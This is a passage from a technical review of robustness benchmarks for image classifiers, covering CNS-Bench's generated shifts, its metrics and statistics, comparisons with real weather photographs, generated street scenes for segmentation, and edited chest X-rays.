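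The measure comes from ImageNet-C, where dividing by AlexNet's errors was meant to make easy and hard corruptions comparable. Like the accuracy drop, it ignores the starting point, so it can make a better network look worse. Hendrycks and Dietterich give VGG-11, a network slightly newer than AlexNet, a relative error of 1.74 for JPEG compression. AlexNet's error rose by 17.2 points, from 43.5% on clean photographs to 60.7% on compressed ones. VGG-11's error rose 1.74 times as much, by 29.9 points, from 31.0% to 60.9%. The two networks are about equally good on compressed photographs, and VGG-11 is 12.5 points better on clean ones. An earlier version of the ImageNet-C paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), interprets such scores as a sign that "robustness in itself declined from AlexNet to ResNet". That use of the word "robustness"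 is defensible, but a lower relative error is a poor reason to choose AlexNet over a newer network.

When the ratios are averaged, a shift that barely affects AlexNet can dominate the result. Suppose AlexNet's errors rise by 0.8 for one shift and 0.1 for another. A classifier with rises of 0.4 and 0.05 scores 0.5 on both shifts and therefore on average. A second classifier, with rises of 0.2 and 0.1, scores 0.25 and 1, which average 0.625, although its errors rise by a third less in total. Something similar probably happened to two CLIP models in CNS-Bench. The summed drops are 0.25 for CLIP's ResNet-50 and 0.17 for its ViT-B/32, but their relative errors are almost equal, at 0.587 and 0.591.

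The supplement also gives an absolute corruption error, which divides the summed error rates without subtracting E(0). ConvNeXt V2-Huge has a lower absolute error than CLIP's ViT-L/14 (0.283 versus 0.445) but a higher relative error (0.553 versus 0.228).

### Failure points

The failure point of an image is the smallest shift scale at which the classifier gets it wrong:

failure point = min { s : f(x(s)) ≠ y }

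Here x(s) is the image at scale s and y is its label. CNS-Bench tests only five nonzero scales, so a failure point of 1.5 means the classifier was right at 1.0 and wrong at 1.5. The failure-point distribution is a histogram that shows the share of images the classifier first gets wrong at each scale.

If a classifier never recovered after its first error, the share of images failing first at each scale would equal the fall in accuracy since the previous scale, and this histogram would add nothing to the accuracy figures. For ResNet-50, those falls are 0.01, 0.01, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.08. Anything above these values comes from images that the classifier gets wrong at one scale and right again at a higher one. The histogram doesn't show these recoveries, so a fox that a classifier misses only at scale 1.0 counts the same as one it misses at every scale from 1.0 upwards.

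Recoveries can distort the histogram. If a shift has no effect and a classifier gets a random 10% of the images wrong at each scale, then 10% of the images fail first at 0.5, 9% at 1.0 and 8.1% at 1.5. Over the five scales, 41% of the images receive a failure point, and weak shifts appear to cause the most failures. Real errors are far more consistent than this, but a tester should still report how often the classifier recovers.

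A stronger change doesn't always make a picture harder for a model. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tested nine vision-language models on computed corruptions at low, medium and high severity, and counted a violation whenever accuracy dropped more at one severity than at the next one up. Violation rates were substantial, and a blur that imitates frosted glass lowered accuracy most at low severity and least at high severity on both test datasets. The paper attributes the violations to the models because its corruptions are deterministic. This rules out random variation in the corruptions, but some small violations could still depend on which questions were in the test.

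### Comparing architectures

The architecture comparison uses five classifiers with similar numbers of parameters, all trained on the same labelled ImageNet photographs. ResNet-152 and ConvNeXt-B are convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image. ViT-B/16 and DeiT3-B are transformers, which divide the image into patches and relate every patch to every other. VMamba is a state-space model, which processes image patches as sequences.

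| Classifier | Relative error | Absolute error | Accuracy at scale 0 | Accuracy at scale 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba | 0.574 | 0.371 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| DeiT3-B | 0.610 | 0.396 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.686 | 0.359 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.790 | 0.498 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.926 | 0.569 | 0.87 | 0.69 |

Dünkel and colleagues conclude that state-space models are more robust than transformers and convolutional networks, but the evidence is weak. It comes from one state-space model, whose relative error is only 0.036 lower than DeiT3-B's and whose absolute error is higher than ConvNeXt-B's.

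DeiT3-B and ViT-B/16 have essentially the same architecture, but DeiT3-B's developers used a more modern training recipe. Their relative errors in the table differ by 0.316, nearly as much as the 0.352 between VMamba and ViT-B/16, the best and worst of the five classifiers. For someone choosing or building a classifier, the training recipe looks at least as important as the architecture.

### When the ranking depends on the scale

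The results for VMamba and ConvNeXt-B also show why a single number can be misleading. ConvNeXt-B is 2 points more accurate on base images and at scale 0.5, and 1 point more accurate at 1.0. The two are level at 1.5 and 2.0, and VMamba is 1 point more accurate at 2.5. The better classifier therefore depends on how much snow or fog the user expects.

The crossings are sharper for individual shifts. In the painting style, ViT-B/16 has the smallest accuracy drop of the five classifiers at a low scale but falls behind the others at high scales. Because it starts from a lower accuracy than the other four, its smaller drop on mild paintings doesn't necessarily mean it recognises more of them. In the cartoon style, the order stays the same at every scale.

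To decide whether a change of rank is real, Dünkel and colleagues give two classifiers the same rank if the one-sigma confidence intervals of their accuracies overlap. A one-sigma interval extends one standard error on each side. There are about 2,290 images per shift and scale, so the standard error for a classifier with 80% accuracy is

√( 0.8 × 0.2 / 2,290 ) = 0.0084

Two such classifiers get different ranks if their scores differ by more than about 1.7 points. If each were tested on its own set of images, two equally good classifiers would differ by that much about 16% of the time. That rule is lenient for a study that makes 700 comparisons (ten pairs of classifiers, on 14 shifts at five scales).

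But all the classifiers are tested on the same images, so chance affects their scores in similar ways. If exactly one of two classifiers is right on 10% of the images, the standard error of their difference in accuracy is √(0.10 / 2,290), or 0.66 percentage points, and equally good classifiers would get different ranks only about 1% of the time. The rule can be too lenient or quite strict, depending on how often two classifiers disagree. Testing the difference directly on the shared images would avoid this problem.

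Crossings also occur with ordinary photographs. Dünkel and colleagues reduced the contrast of photographs in seven steps, using the ImageNet-C method, and the ranking of ConvNeXt and DeiT3 models changed. Objects lost during image generation can't explain this result, which makes it more plausible that the crossings in CNS-Bench are real, although it doesn't confirm any particular one.

### Snow, cartoons and the "comic book" answer

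The number of first failures grows gradually with the scale for heavy snow, whereas most first failures for the cartoon style occur around scale 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues explain that the pattern for snow is gradual because snow mainly covers or disturbs parts of the picture, while a style can change the appearance of the whole object.

A jump like this could also come from the images, because equal steps in the slider don't guarantee equal changes in the picture. If most of the pictures turn into cartoons between 1.0 and 1.5, every classifier will seem to fail abruptly. The images can't fully explain the jump in the painting results, because ConvNeXt-B's failures increase sharply at 1.5 while DeiT3-B's increase gradually on the same pictures. They might explain the jump for cartoons, where the classifiers tend to fail at the same scale.

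Another possible cause, which Dünkel and colleagues suspect, is that classifiers answer "comic book". Each classifier can choose from all 1,000 ImageNet labels, so it can give this answer even though "comic book" isn't one of the 100 classes in the test. Dünkel and colleagues don't report how often classifiers gave it, which would be easy to count.

Whether labelling a cartoon fox "comic book" is an error depends on what the classifier is for. It is a miss if the system has to find every picture of a fox, but it may be a reasonable description of the picture. ImageNet forces the classifier to choose one label, and nothing in the classifier's training establishes that the animal takes priority over the medium. The same problem could affect other shifts. For example, a classifier could reasonably label a plush koala "teddy", which is also an ImageNet class.

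To find out whether the classifier still recognised the fox, a tester can delete the "comic book" score and take the next-best answer. Suppose a classifier gets 90% of base images right. At scale 2.0 it gets 50% right, answers "comic book" for 30% and gives other wrong answers for 20%. If the next-best answer is correct for two thirds of the "comic book" images, accuracy rises to 70%. Half of the 40-point drop would then come from a conflict between two labels, and the other half from the classifier no longer recognising the animal well enough.

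Restricting every classifier to the 100 tested classes would also remove "comic book", but it would rule out real mistakes such as "kit fox" for a red fox, because kit foxes aren't among the tested classes. It is better to keep the strict score and report the share of "comic book" answers beside it.

### Are larger models more robust?

Dünkel and colleagues compared five sizes of DeiT3. The fourth column gives the average over the five nonzero scales, calculated from the rounded accuracies in their supplement.

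| DeiT3 size | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy on ImageNet photographs | Average accuracy on shifted images | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 22 | 81.3% | 86.4% | 0.747 |
| Medium | 39 | 82.9% | 86.6% | 0.758 |
| Base | 87 | 83.7% | 86.4% | 0.610 |
| Large | 304 | 84.6% | 86.8% | 0.574 |
| Huge | 632 | 85.1% | 87.8% | 0.583 |

Relative error generally falls as the models grow, but not at every step. The largest improvement, from Medium to Base, is the least convincing because Base is no more accurate than Medium or Small on the shifted images. Its relative error is lower mainly because it is about a percentage point less accurate on the base images, so its accuracy drops less between the two sets.

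Larger models are also more accurate on ordinary photographs, and classifiers that do better on those usually do better on shifted images too. The team therefore asked whether size still matters among models with the same ordinary accuracy. A partial correlation answers this by removing from size and shifted accuracy whatever a straight-line fit to ordinary accuracy can predict, and then correlating what is left. With x for model size, y for shifted accuracy, z for ordinary accuracy and r for the usual correlation between two of them,

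r(x, y given z) = ( r_xy − r_xz · r_yz ) / √( (1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²) )

Dünkel and colleagues report a value of −0.358 for the DeiT3 family, which they call significantly negative. They attribute the improvement to higher ordinary accuracy rather than to additional parameters.

The partial correlation is weak support for that conclusion. With only five models, a value at least this far from zero would occur about 64% of the time even if size and shifted accuracy were otherwise unrelated. The team may have used many more data points, for example one for each shift and scale, but those would come from the same five models and wouldn't be independent.

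The averages in the table even point the other way. They give r_xy = 0.96, r_xz = 0.82 and r_yz = 0.72, so the partial correlation is

(0.96 − 0.82 × 0.72) / √( (1 − 0.82²)(1 − 0.72²) ) ≈ 0.94

This result depends heavily on one model, DeiT3-Huge, and on rounded values, so it isn't good evidence that size helps on its own. But it shows that the sign depends on how the calculation is set up.

If larger models are more accurate on ordinary photographs, and that advantage carries over to shifted images, then a larger model is a sensible choice for someone who expects snow, even if the partial correlation is zero. The correction only shows whether size brings more robustness than ordinary accuracy would predict.

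The team applied a similar correction to the architectures by fitting a line to the accuracies of 16 ImageNet-trained models and measuring how far each one lies above or below it. After this correction, ConvNeXt-B ranked above DeiT3-B, although its relative error is higher. The order changed because the corrected score uses accuracy on shifted images, while the relative error uses the drop in accuracy. The correction itself can hardly explain the change, because the two models have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet photographs (83.8% and 83.7%).

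### Pre-training

The team also compared ways to prepare the same transformer, ViT-B/16, before its final training on ImageNet's labels. DINOv1, MAE and MoCo v3 are self-supervised methods, which first train the model on ImageNet photographs without labels. Another method first trains it on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection with labels.

| Preparation of ViT-B/16 | Relative error, main paper | Relative error, supplement |
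|---|---|---|
| DINOv1 | 0.636 | 0.676 |
| MoCo v3 | 0.669 | 0.669 |
| Labels from ImageNet-21k | 0.722 | 0.722 |
| MAE | 0.732 | 0.732 |
| None, ImageNet labels only | 0.926 | 0.926 |

Dünkel and colleagues name DINOv1 as the best method, but the supplement's figure puts it slightly behind MoCo v3. Another entry for DINOv1 also looks wrong. Its accuracy is 0.84 at both 2.0 and 2.5, while every other classifier in the table loses between 3 and 9 points over that step. The supplement lists its drops as 0.07 and 0.04, which can't both be right if the accuracy is the same. Judging by models with similar relative errors, its accuracy at 2.5 is probably about 0.78. There is no good reason to prefer DINOv1 to MoCo v3 until somebody runs DINOv1 again.

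The broader claim that self-supervised pre-training helps more than additional labelled data holds for DINOv1 and MoCo v3, but MAE is slightly worse than ImageNet-21k. DeiT3-B uses the same kind of transformer and trains only on ImageNet's labels, yet it scores 0.610, better than all of them. Pre-training clearly improves on the old training recipe, but these results don't show that it would improve on a modern one.

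### Diffusion classifiers

A diffusion model can also classify images. The classifier adds noise to a picture and asks the model to predict that noise once for each possible label. It then chooses the label that gives the smallest average error:

answer = argmin over y of E ‖ ε̂(xₜ, y) − ε ‖²

This is a generative classifier, because it estimates how likely the picture is given each label. An ordinary, discriminative classifier learns only to separate the labels. The generative approach takes a lot of compute, since it needs many noise predictions for every label. Dünkel and colleagues used about 4,000 GPU hours on one diffusion classifier, compared with about 1,000 for benchmarking all the others.

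They therefore used a subset of roughly 12,000 snow and cartoon images. The average accuracy drop was 0.106 for the diffusion classifier, 0.07 for a supervised ViT and 0.05 for MAE, and the gap grew with the shift scale. They conclude that diffusion classifiers are less robust than discriminative ones. (The team replaced the squared error in the formula with the absolute error, because that had worked best in earlier research.)

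Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. The generative classifier did best on the difficult part of the test in all five of their benchmarks, four with images and one with text. In one benchmark, Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background usually matches the bird in the training pictures. The diffusion classifier was right 79.4% of the time on its worst group of birds, compared with 32.2% for a normally trained ResNet on its own worst group. On tissue images from a hospital that supplied no training data, the figures were 90.8% and 78.3%.

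The two studies test different abilities:

| | Li and colleagues | CNS-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | A misleading cue stops matching the label, or the data come from a new place or time | The weather or style of the whole picture |
| Training data | Each benchmark's own training set | ImageNet |
| Image classifiers for comparison | ResNets trained from scratch | ViT, MAE and MoCo v3 |
| Score | Accuracy on the worst group or the new data | Accuracy drop |

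In Waterbirds, the bird looks the same on either background. A discriminative classifier can get most training pictures right from the background alone, and further training then does little to teach it about the bird. A generative classifier has to model the whole picture, including the bird. Li and colleagues support this explanation with measurements from their text benchmark. As training continued, examples with the misleading cue soon stopped influencing the discriminative model, while the generative model kept learning from them.

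That advantage may not help with cartoons, where the fox itself looks different. A model that has learned in detail what photographed foxes look like could score all 1,000 labels as poor matches for the drawing. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tests it. Li and colleagues do show in a simple simulation that the advantage has limits. Their generative method was almost unaffected by the misleading cue when the object's own features were consistent, but did worse than the discriminative method when those features varied more.

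The choice of competing models also matters. Li and colleagues trained every model from scratch to keep differences in pre-training from affecting the comparison, which is fair for studying the two approaches. But their ResNets may be easier to beat than MAE, which had the smallest drop of the three in CNS-Bench.

Results on existing pictures are also mixed. Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, tested the same kind of diffusion classifier against a ViT-B/16:

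| Test set | Diffusion classifier | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, 100 classes | 90.3% | 94.2% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) | 38.3% | 52.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 53.7% | 52.0% |

The diffusion classifier is far behind on renditions. On drawings the two are about level, given that each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points because Chen and colleagues used only ten images per class. The diffusion classifier's accuracy drops less from photographs to drawings (37 points compared with 42), so it is the more robust of the two by that measure. CNS-Bench's result is reasonable evidence about one diffusion classifier under snow and cartoon shifts, but it is not enough for a general claim about generative classifiers.

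### What a report should state

Dünkel and colleagues encourage reporting accuracy at each scale instead of a single combined score. The results should always include accuracy at scale 0, so that readers can calculate every drop and see when a small one is due to low initial accuracy. Plotting a separate curve for each shift is also worthwhile, because an average over snow and cartoons doesn't show how accuracy changes under either shift.

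Each accuracy drop needs a confidence interval that takes the pairing of images into account. Let b be the share of images that a classifier gets right at scale 0 and wrong at scale s, and c the share for which the reverse is true. For n images,

drop = b − c, with standard error √( ( b + c − (b − c)² ) / n )

With b = 0.14, c = 0.02 and n = 2,290, the drop is 12 points, with a 95% interval of about ± 1.6 points. This interval treats the images as independent, but each class has about 23 images, and a classifier that fails on one snowy mailbox may well fail on others. If the correlation within a class is 0.1, the interval should be about 1.8 times as wide. Testers can account for this with a bootstrap that repeatedly draws whole classes at random, with replacement, and recalculates the drop each time. They can use the same method for the difference between two classifiers, with the same draws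 for both.

The details of how the testers made the images belong next to the scores, because a different filter or generator would produce a different test:

| Item | What to state | Values for CNS-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | Share of images left, for each shift | 46% overall, with at least 5,000 images per shift |
| Filter | Networks, thresholds and rule | CLIP and DINOv2; removes an image if two of four scores are low |
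| Selection of seeds | Whether every scale has to pass | Yes |
| Generator | Exact model and version | Stable Diffusion 2.0 with ImageNet* words |
| Sampling | Sampler, steps and guidance weight | DDIM, 100 steps, 7.5 |
| Adapter | Training descriptions, scales and active steps | "(class) in (shift)", 0 to 2.5, last 75 steps |

The yield for each shift is particularly useful. If 80% of the fog images survive the filter but only 20% of the tattoo images do, the tattoo score describes a much more heavily filtered set. Testers should also mark every classifier that shares a network with the filter, and publish each classifier's answer for each image. Other researchers could then count the "comic book" answers or apply a stricter filter without rerunning 40 classifiers.

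A tester who replaces Stable Diffusion with a newer model should give the test a new version number and rerun the old classifiers on it. Otherwise, a classifier may score 3 points higher than last year's only because the new images are clearer.

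## Comparing results on generated images with results on real photographs

A car company that tests its system on generated snow wants to know how the system will perform in real snow. A tester can check whether generated images look real, whether classifiers rank in the same order on them as on photographs, and whether results on them predict how much accuracy a classifier will lose on photographs. Images can pass any one of these checks and fail the others, so each needs separate evidence.

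### What each claim requires

Testers compare generated images with real photographs to show that the generated ones look real, as in the FID comparison with ImageNet. Dünkel and colleagues also took two real weather photographs and used CLIP to find the five generated images closest to each. These are the best matches from a large collection, so they show only that some generated images resemble real ones. Starting from randomly chosen generated images would be a fairer check.

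A claim about ranking requires many classifiers, each tested on both kinds of image. The usual summary is the Pearson correlation. With xᵢ for classifier i's score on generated images, yᵢ for its score on photographs, and x̄ and ȳ for the averages,

r = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² )

Accuracy on ordinary photographs already predicts fairly well how classifiers will rank under many shifts, because a classifier that is good in clear weather is often good in fog too. Generated fog images are therefore useful for ranking only if accuracy on them correlates more strongly with accuracy on real fog than accuracy on ordinary photographs does.

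Accuracy drops on generated and real images can be perfectly correlated and still differ in size. Suppose three classifiers lose 2, 4 and 6 points on generated snow and 14, 18 and 22 points on real snow. The correlation is exactly 1, but the generated test underestimates the drop by 12 to 16 points. To predict the size, a tester has to compare the drops themselves at matching severity, but the shift scale has no unit that could be matched to real weather.

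Comparing scores on generated and real images is also informative only if the score can vary. Park and colleagues repeated part of their moral-judgement test on 1,000 real photographs with matching captions, and a summary score for ranking changed by at most 0.01. But that score was about 0.94 for every model they tested, so the small change is weak evidence that generated and real images are interchangeable.

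### Generated weather and real weather photographs

CNS-Bench includes one direct comparison with photographs of real weather. For *OOD-CV*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021) collected photographs from the internet of ten kinds of object, such as cars and motorbikes. Each photograph differs from the training set in one respect: shape, pose, texture, surroundings or weather. Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the OOD-CV training photographs, then tested it on the real weather photographs and on generated images of the same ten categories in snow, rain and fog.

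On the generated images, accuracy stayed near 95% up to scale 1.5 and began to fall at 2.0, most steeply for fog. It remained above the accuracy on real photographs throughout. The real results were much lower:

| Weather in the photograph | Images | Accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 273 | 70.3% | 3 points |
| Rain | 74 | 66.2% | 5 points |
| Fog | 24 | 62.5% | 10 points |
| Unknown | 129 | 66.7% | 4 points |
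| All | 500 | 68.4% | 2 points |

Fog was the hardest condition in both tests, but 24 photographs are too few to confirm this, because the 8-point gap between snow and fog has a standard error of about 10 points.

OOD-CV labels these photographs only as "weather", so Dünkel and colleagues used CLIP to sort them by type of weather. CLIP compared each photograph with captions that mentioned snow, rain, fog or none of them, and the best match became the label. This procedure left about a quarter of the photographs as "unknown". It labelled the generated images almost perfectly, which suggests that generated weather is more typical and easier to identify than weather in real photographs.

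Weather accounts for only part of the gap of about 27 points between 95% and 68.4%. Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 that scored 69.2% on the weather photographs and 85.2% on ordinary ones. If the network in CNS-Bench is similar, about 10 of the 27 points come from the difference between clean generated images and ordinary photographs. The remaining 17 or so would be the drop due to weather in real photographs, compared with almost no drop on generated images up to scale 1.5.

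Dünkel and colleagues suggest that the real photographs contain difficulties besides weather, such as noise, low image quality and small image size. They show one snowy object that is only partly in the picture and another that is partly hidden. Extra difficulties of this kind can lower a classifier's score further. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the score fell by 16 points with weather alone, 11 with an unfamiliar pose alone and 35 with both.

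Zhao and colleagues manually removed photographs with more than one nuisance. However, their five nuisances didn't include occlusion, which *OOD-CV-v2* (2023) later added, so partly hidden objects could have remained in the weather photographs.

The "unknown" group also gives some support to the explanation. If weather caused most of the errors, photographs in which CLIP couldn't clearly identify the weather should be easier to classify. The classifier was right on 66.7% of them and 69.0% of the rest, which is no real difference. This isn't conclusive, because CLIP may also be unsure when a picture is poor.

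The other possibility is that the generated weather is too easy. Dünkel and colleagues interpret the flat part of the curve as slight changes, such as snow on parts of the surroundings. Because their adapters start late, the object also tends to stay whole and in plain view, whereas a real snowstorm may bury half the car. Treating such occlusion as a separate nuisance makes the test cleaner, but it leaves out an effect that a car company needs to know about.

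Both explanations are probably partly right, and the comparison can't separate them. To help separate them, a tester could use an image editor to add snow to ordinary OOD-CV photographs, keeping the original noise, size and pose. People could then rate how much snow covers the object in the edited and the real snow photographs, and the tester could compare accuracy at equal ratings. If the classifier still did much worse on the real snow photographs, other nuisances would be the more likely cause.

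Until then, the accuracy at a given scale shouldn't be taken as a prediction of accuracy in real weather. The comparison also can't support a claim about how classifiers rank, because its published results cover only one, a ResNet-50.

### Forty segmentation models in real and generated weather

Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, provide much better evidence about ranking. They tested 40 networks for semantic segmentation, which means labelling every pixel of a picture as road, car, person and so on. All 40 had learned only from Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street scenes. The score is the mean intersection over union (mIoU). With P for the pixels that the network assigns to a class and L for those that truly belong to it,

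IoU = |P ∩ L| / |P ∪ L|

and mIoU is the average over the classes.

A test image for this task needs a correct label for every pixel, so the generation starts from the labels. Loiseau and colleagues used ControlNet, an add-on to Stable Diffusion that accepts a picture as an extra input, and trained it on Cityscapes photographs and their label maps. This training used no photographs of the target conditions, such as snow. They gave the trained model the label map of a validation photograph and a caption ending in a phrase such as "in snow". The model generated a snowy street with cars and pavements in the positions marked on the map.

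For the real results, they ran the same 40 networks on ACDC, which contains driving photographs in fog, rain, snow and darkness, and on photographs of Indian roads. The table gives the correlation between generated and real scores for several generators:

| Source of test images | Night | Rain | Snow | Fog | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
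| SDXL, a larger version | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| TSIT, an older type of generator | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 | – | – |
| Physics-based fog simulator | – | – | – | 0.82 | – |

If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the chance that both tests put two randomly chosen models in the same order is

½ + arcsin(r) / π

A correlation of r = 0.85 between scores on generated night scenes and scores on real ones corresponds to ranking 82% of pairs of networks in the same order. Scores on ordinary Cityscapes photographs had less than half that correlation with real night scores, which corresponds to at most 64% of pairs. Generated night scenes therefore help in choosing between models before anyone has collected photographs at night, although the order of two closely matched models remains much less certain. The 40 networks also range from small, old ones to large, recent ones, which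 makes a high correlation easier to obtain.

With 40 independent models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.85 runs from about 0.73 to 0.92. Many of the models are variants of the same design, so the true uncertainty is greater. The small differences between Stable Diffusion and TSIT don't show that either is better. However, TSIT needs real photographs of the target condition for training, which removes much of the reason for generating test images.

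For fog, images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 gave a correlation of 0.77, while plain Cityscapes photographs, which have no fog, gave 0.78. Only the larger generator was clearly more useful than these photographs. A fairly high correlation is therefore not enough to show that generated images help, unless it is compared with a baseline.

Loiseau and colleagues also report FID, so their results show directly how little a realistic appearance can reveal about ranking:

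| Real condition | Test images | FID (lower is closer) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | Cityscapes, unchanged | 236.5 | below 0.43 |
| Night | TSIT | 254.2 | 0.83 |
| Night | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 180.2 | 0.85 |
| Fog | Cityscapes, unchanged | 184.8 | 0.78 |
| Fog | Computed fog corruption | 191.1 | 0.70 |
| Fog | Physics-based simulator | 182.8 | 0.82 |
| Fog | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 163.3 | 0.77 |

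A better FID doesn't guarantee that generated images will rank models as real photographs do. By FID, TSIT's night scenes are further from real ones than unchanged Cityscapes photographs are, yet model rankings based on them are far more accurate. In fog, Stable Diffusion 1.5 has the best FID of the four sources but only the third-best correlation with results on real photographs. FID is also a poor fit for this comparison because it is affected by differences in street layout between the datasets. Testers who want to rank models should instead measure how closely rankings on generated images match those on real photographs.

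A high overall correlation can hide weak correlations for individual classes. For cars, the correlation was between 0.61 and 0.78 in every condition, but it was only 0.03 for walls in fog, 0.07 for sky in rain and −0.16 for bicycles in India. Loiseau and colleagues attribute the bicycle result to how rarely bicycles appear in the Indian photographs. The average score is a poor basis for choosing a model when cyclists are the main concern.

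The test with generated weather images depends on the label map still being correct after the weather is changed. This is least certain for snow, which can cover a kerb completely. ACDC's annotators used clear-weather photographs to see what lay behind the snow, so both tests count the hidden kerb as a kerb. But ACDC also marks ambiguous regions, and the generated set doesn't. If the generator leaves out a lamp post that the map includes, the scores will be too low, just as they are with out-of-class images. The correlations therefore support the ranking claim but don't establish the size of the drop.

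About 500 generated images were enough for a stable correlation. Generating them takes roughly half an hour per condition on an older graphics card, at four seconds per image. Loiseau and colleagues propose running such a test first to discard weak prototypes before the more expensive tests on real data, which seems sensible.

They handled invalid images more directly in a second experiment, which tested whether the networks become uncertain about objects they have never learned. They generated 23,040 images by painting objects such as armchairs and penguins into Cityscapes photographs, then picked 656 by hand, leaving out partial objects and unnatural colours. On the hand-picked set, several measures of how well the networks detected unknown objects correlated at around 0.8 with results on real photographs. The correlations were somewhat lower on the full set. As a control, they painted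 in ordinary cars. The networks responded to these much as they do to real cars, so the painting process alone didn't cause the uncertainty.

Loiseau and colleagues also used the generated weather to correct the networks' confidence. They used temperature scaling, which divides a network's scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. A T above 1 makes the network less confident. Values of T chosen on generated images made confidence match accuracy better on real photographs for 90–100% of the networks in the four ACDC conditions, and for 72.5% in India.

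A mixed set of generated images with no rain in it also helped all 40 networks in real rain, so the improvement from generated rain may not mean that it captures how badly real rain affects a network. More likely, most networks are overconfident under any large change, and almost any set of unusual images reveals this.

### Edited chest X-rays

In medicine, the real images a tester needs may be very rare. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, in which air escapes into the space around the lung, by inserting a chest drain. A network trained to detect the condition may learn to recognise the drain instead. Testing for this requires X-rays that show a drain but no pneumothorax. These make up only 1% of CANDID-PTX, a dataset for detecting pneumothorax, and its test set contains just 16 of them.

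In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) made 628 more images by editing. They trained a diffusion model on 487,680 chest X-rays and controlled each edit with two masks. Strong guidance steers the area inside the "edit" mask towards a prompt for a healthy chest. The "keep" mask covers the drain, and the method restores the original image there after every step. Everywhere else, the model can adjust the image without a prompt so that no visible border forms.

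Without the keep mask, the editor tends to remove the drain along with the pneumothorax, because the two usually appear together in its training data. Generated snow has the same confounding problem, but here the tester knows exactly which feature has to stay.

Pérez-García and colleagues compared networks trained on narrow or biased data with networks trained on more suitable data. They scored the lung task with the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true lung areas.

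| Task and edit | Biased network, real → edited | Stronger network, real → edited |
|---|---|---|
| Detect COVID-19; signs of disease removed | 99.1% → 5.5% | 74.4% → 76.0% |
| Detect pneumothorax; drain kept | 93.3% → 17.9% | 93.7% → 81.7% |
| Outline the lungs; pacemaker added | 97.4 → 85.0 | 95.5 → 87.3 |

In the COVID-19 data, all the positive X-rays came from one source and all the negative ones from another. The biased network had learned to recognise the source, so it still predicted COVID-19 after the editor had removed the disease.

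The stronger network serves as a control for bad edits, because it should also have failed if the editing had left the disease visible or ruined the picture. It didn't fail on COVID-19, which is strong evidence that bad edits didn't cause the weaker network's failure. The pacemaker result is less clear because the stronger network also lost 8 points, which could reflect a real weakness or lung borders that moved during editing.

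Edits that move borders can lower a network's score substantially. When the team used the editing method from LANCE to add fluid to the lungs, the stronger network's score fell from 95.5 to about 80. With RadEdit's masks, it fell only to 93.9. A tester using the LANCE method would have reported a 15-point weakness caused mostly by the editing.

Pérez-García and colleagues removed failed edits by discarding those with a directional similarity below 0.2. This is the same kind of score that LANCE uses, but computed with an image-text model for chest X-rays. They acknowledge that it doesn't detect the artefacts that other editors introduce, and warn that a performance drop on edited images may not match performance in real use.

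Their results reproduce the direction of failures that earlier researchers found on real X-rays, but they don't include a correlation across many models. The 75-point drop for pneumothorax is also not an estimate of the drop a hospital would see. If 1% of patients have a drain and no pneumothorax, a 75-point loss on that group lowers overall accuracy by less than one point, though it could still matter a great deal for those patients.

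A few real images are enough to check a failure this large. The network should get about 3 of the 16 real X-rays right if its true accuracy on such cases is 18%, and about 15 if it is 93%. A sample this small couldn't confirm a drop of 5 points, though. Vendrow and colleagues used photographs of real plates to check the effect of missing food in the same way.

### Why useful training images can make poor tests

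Dünkel and colleagues offer one more piece of evidence for the realism of their images. They continued training a ResNet-50 on a mixture of half generated images and half ImageNet photographs, then tested it on real pictures:

| Test set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R (real renditions such as paintings and toys) | 27.34% | 37.57% |
| ImageNet validation photographs | 80.15% | 78.11% |

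A gain of 10 points on real renditions is useful, even with a loss of 2 points on ordinary photographs. It shows that something in the generated images carries over to real art, but a classifier's score on generated cartoons could still differ substantially from its score on real ones.

Training images don't have to be realistic to improve accuracy on real photographs. Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with AugMix, which blends each photograph with heavily distorted copies of itself, and accuracy on real weather photographs rose from 69.2% to 75.2%. Repainting the training photographs with artistic textures instead raised it to 73.6%. Neither method produces anything like snow, so the distorted copies would be unsuitable for estimating how much accuracy a classifier loses in a blizzard. Both methods probably help because they stop the network from relying on fine surface detail.

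Bad images also do less harm in training than in testing. A few images labelled "fox" that show rocks have little influence among thousands of correct training examples, whereas in a test each one counts as an error. In Loiseau and colleagues' experiment with painted-in objects, hand-picking the images improved the test but made no clear difference when they used the images to train a detector of unknown objects. The detector's AUROC, the chance that it scores a pixel from an unknown object higher than an ordinary pixel, rose from 95.6% to 97.2% with the hand-picked images and to 97.3% with all of them.

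The same caution applies to newer work such as *R&D* (2026), which generates driving scenes in varied weather to train segmentation networks. Better results after training would show that the scenes are useful for training, but a tester would still have to compare scores on them with scores on photographs of real weather.

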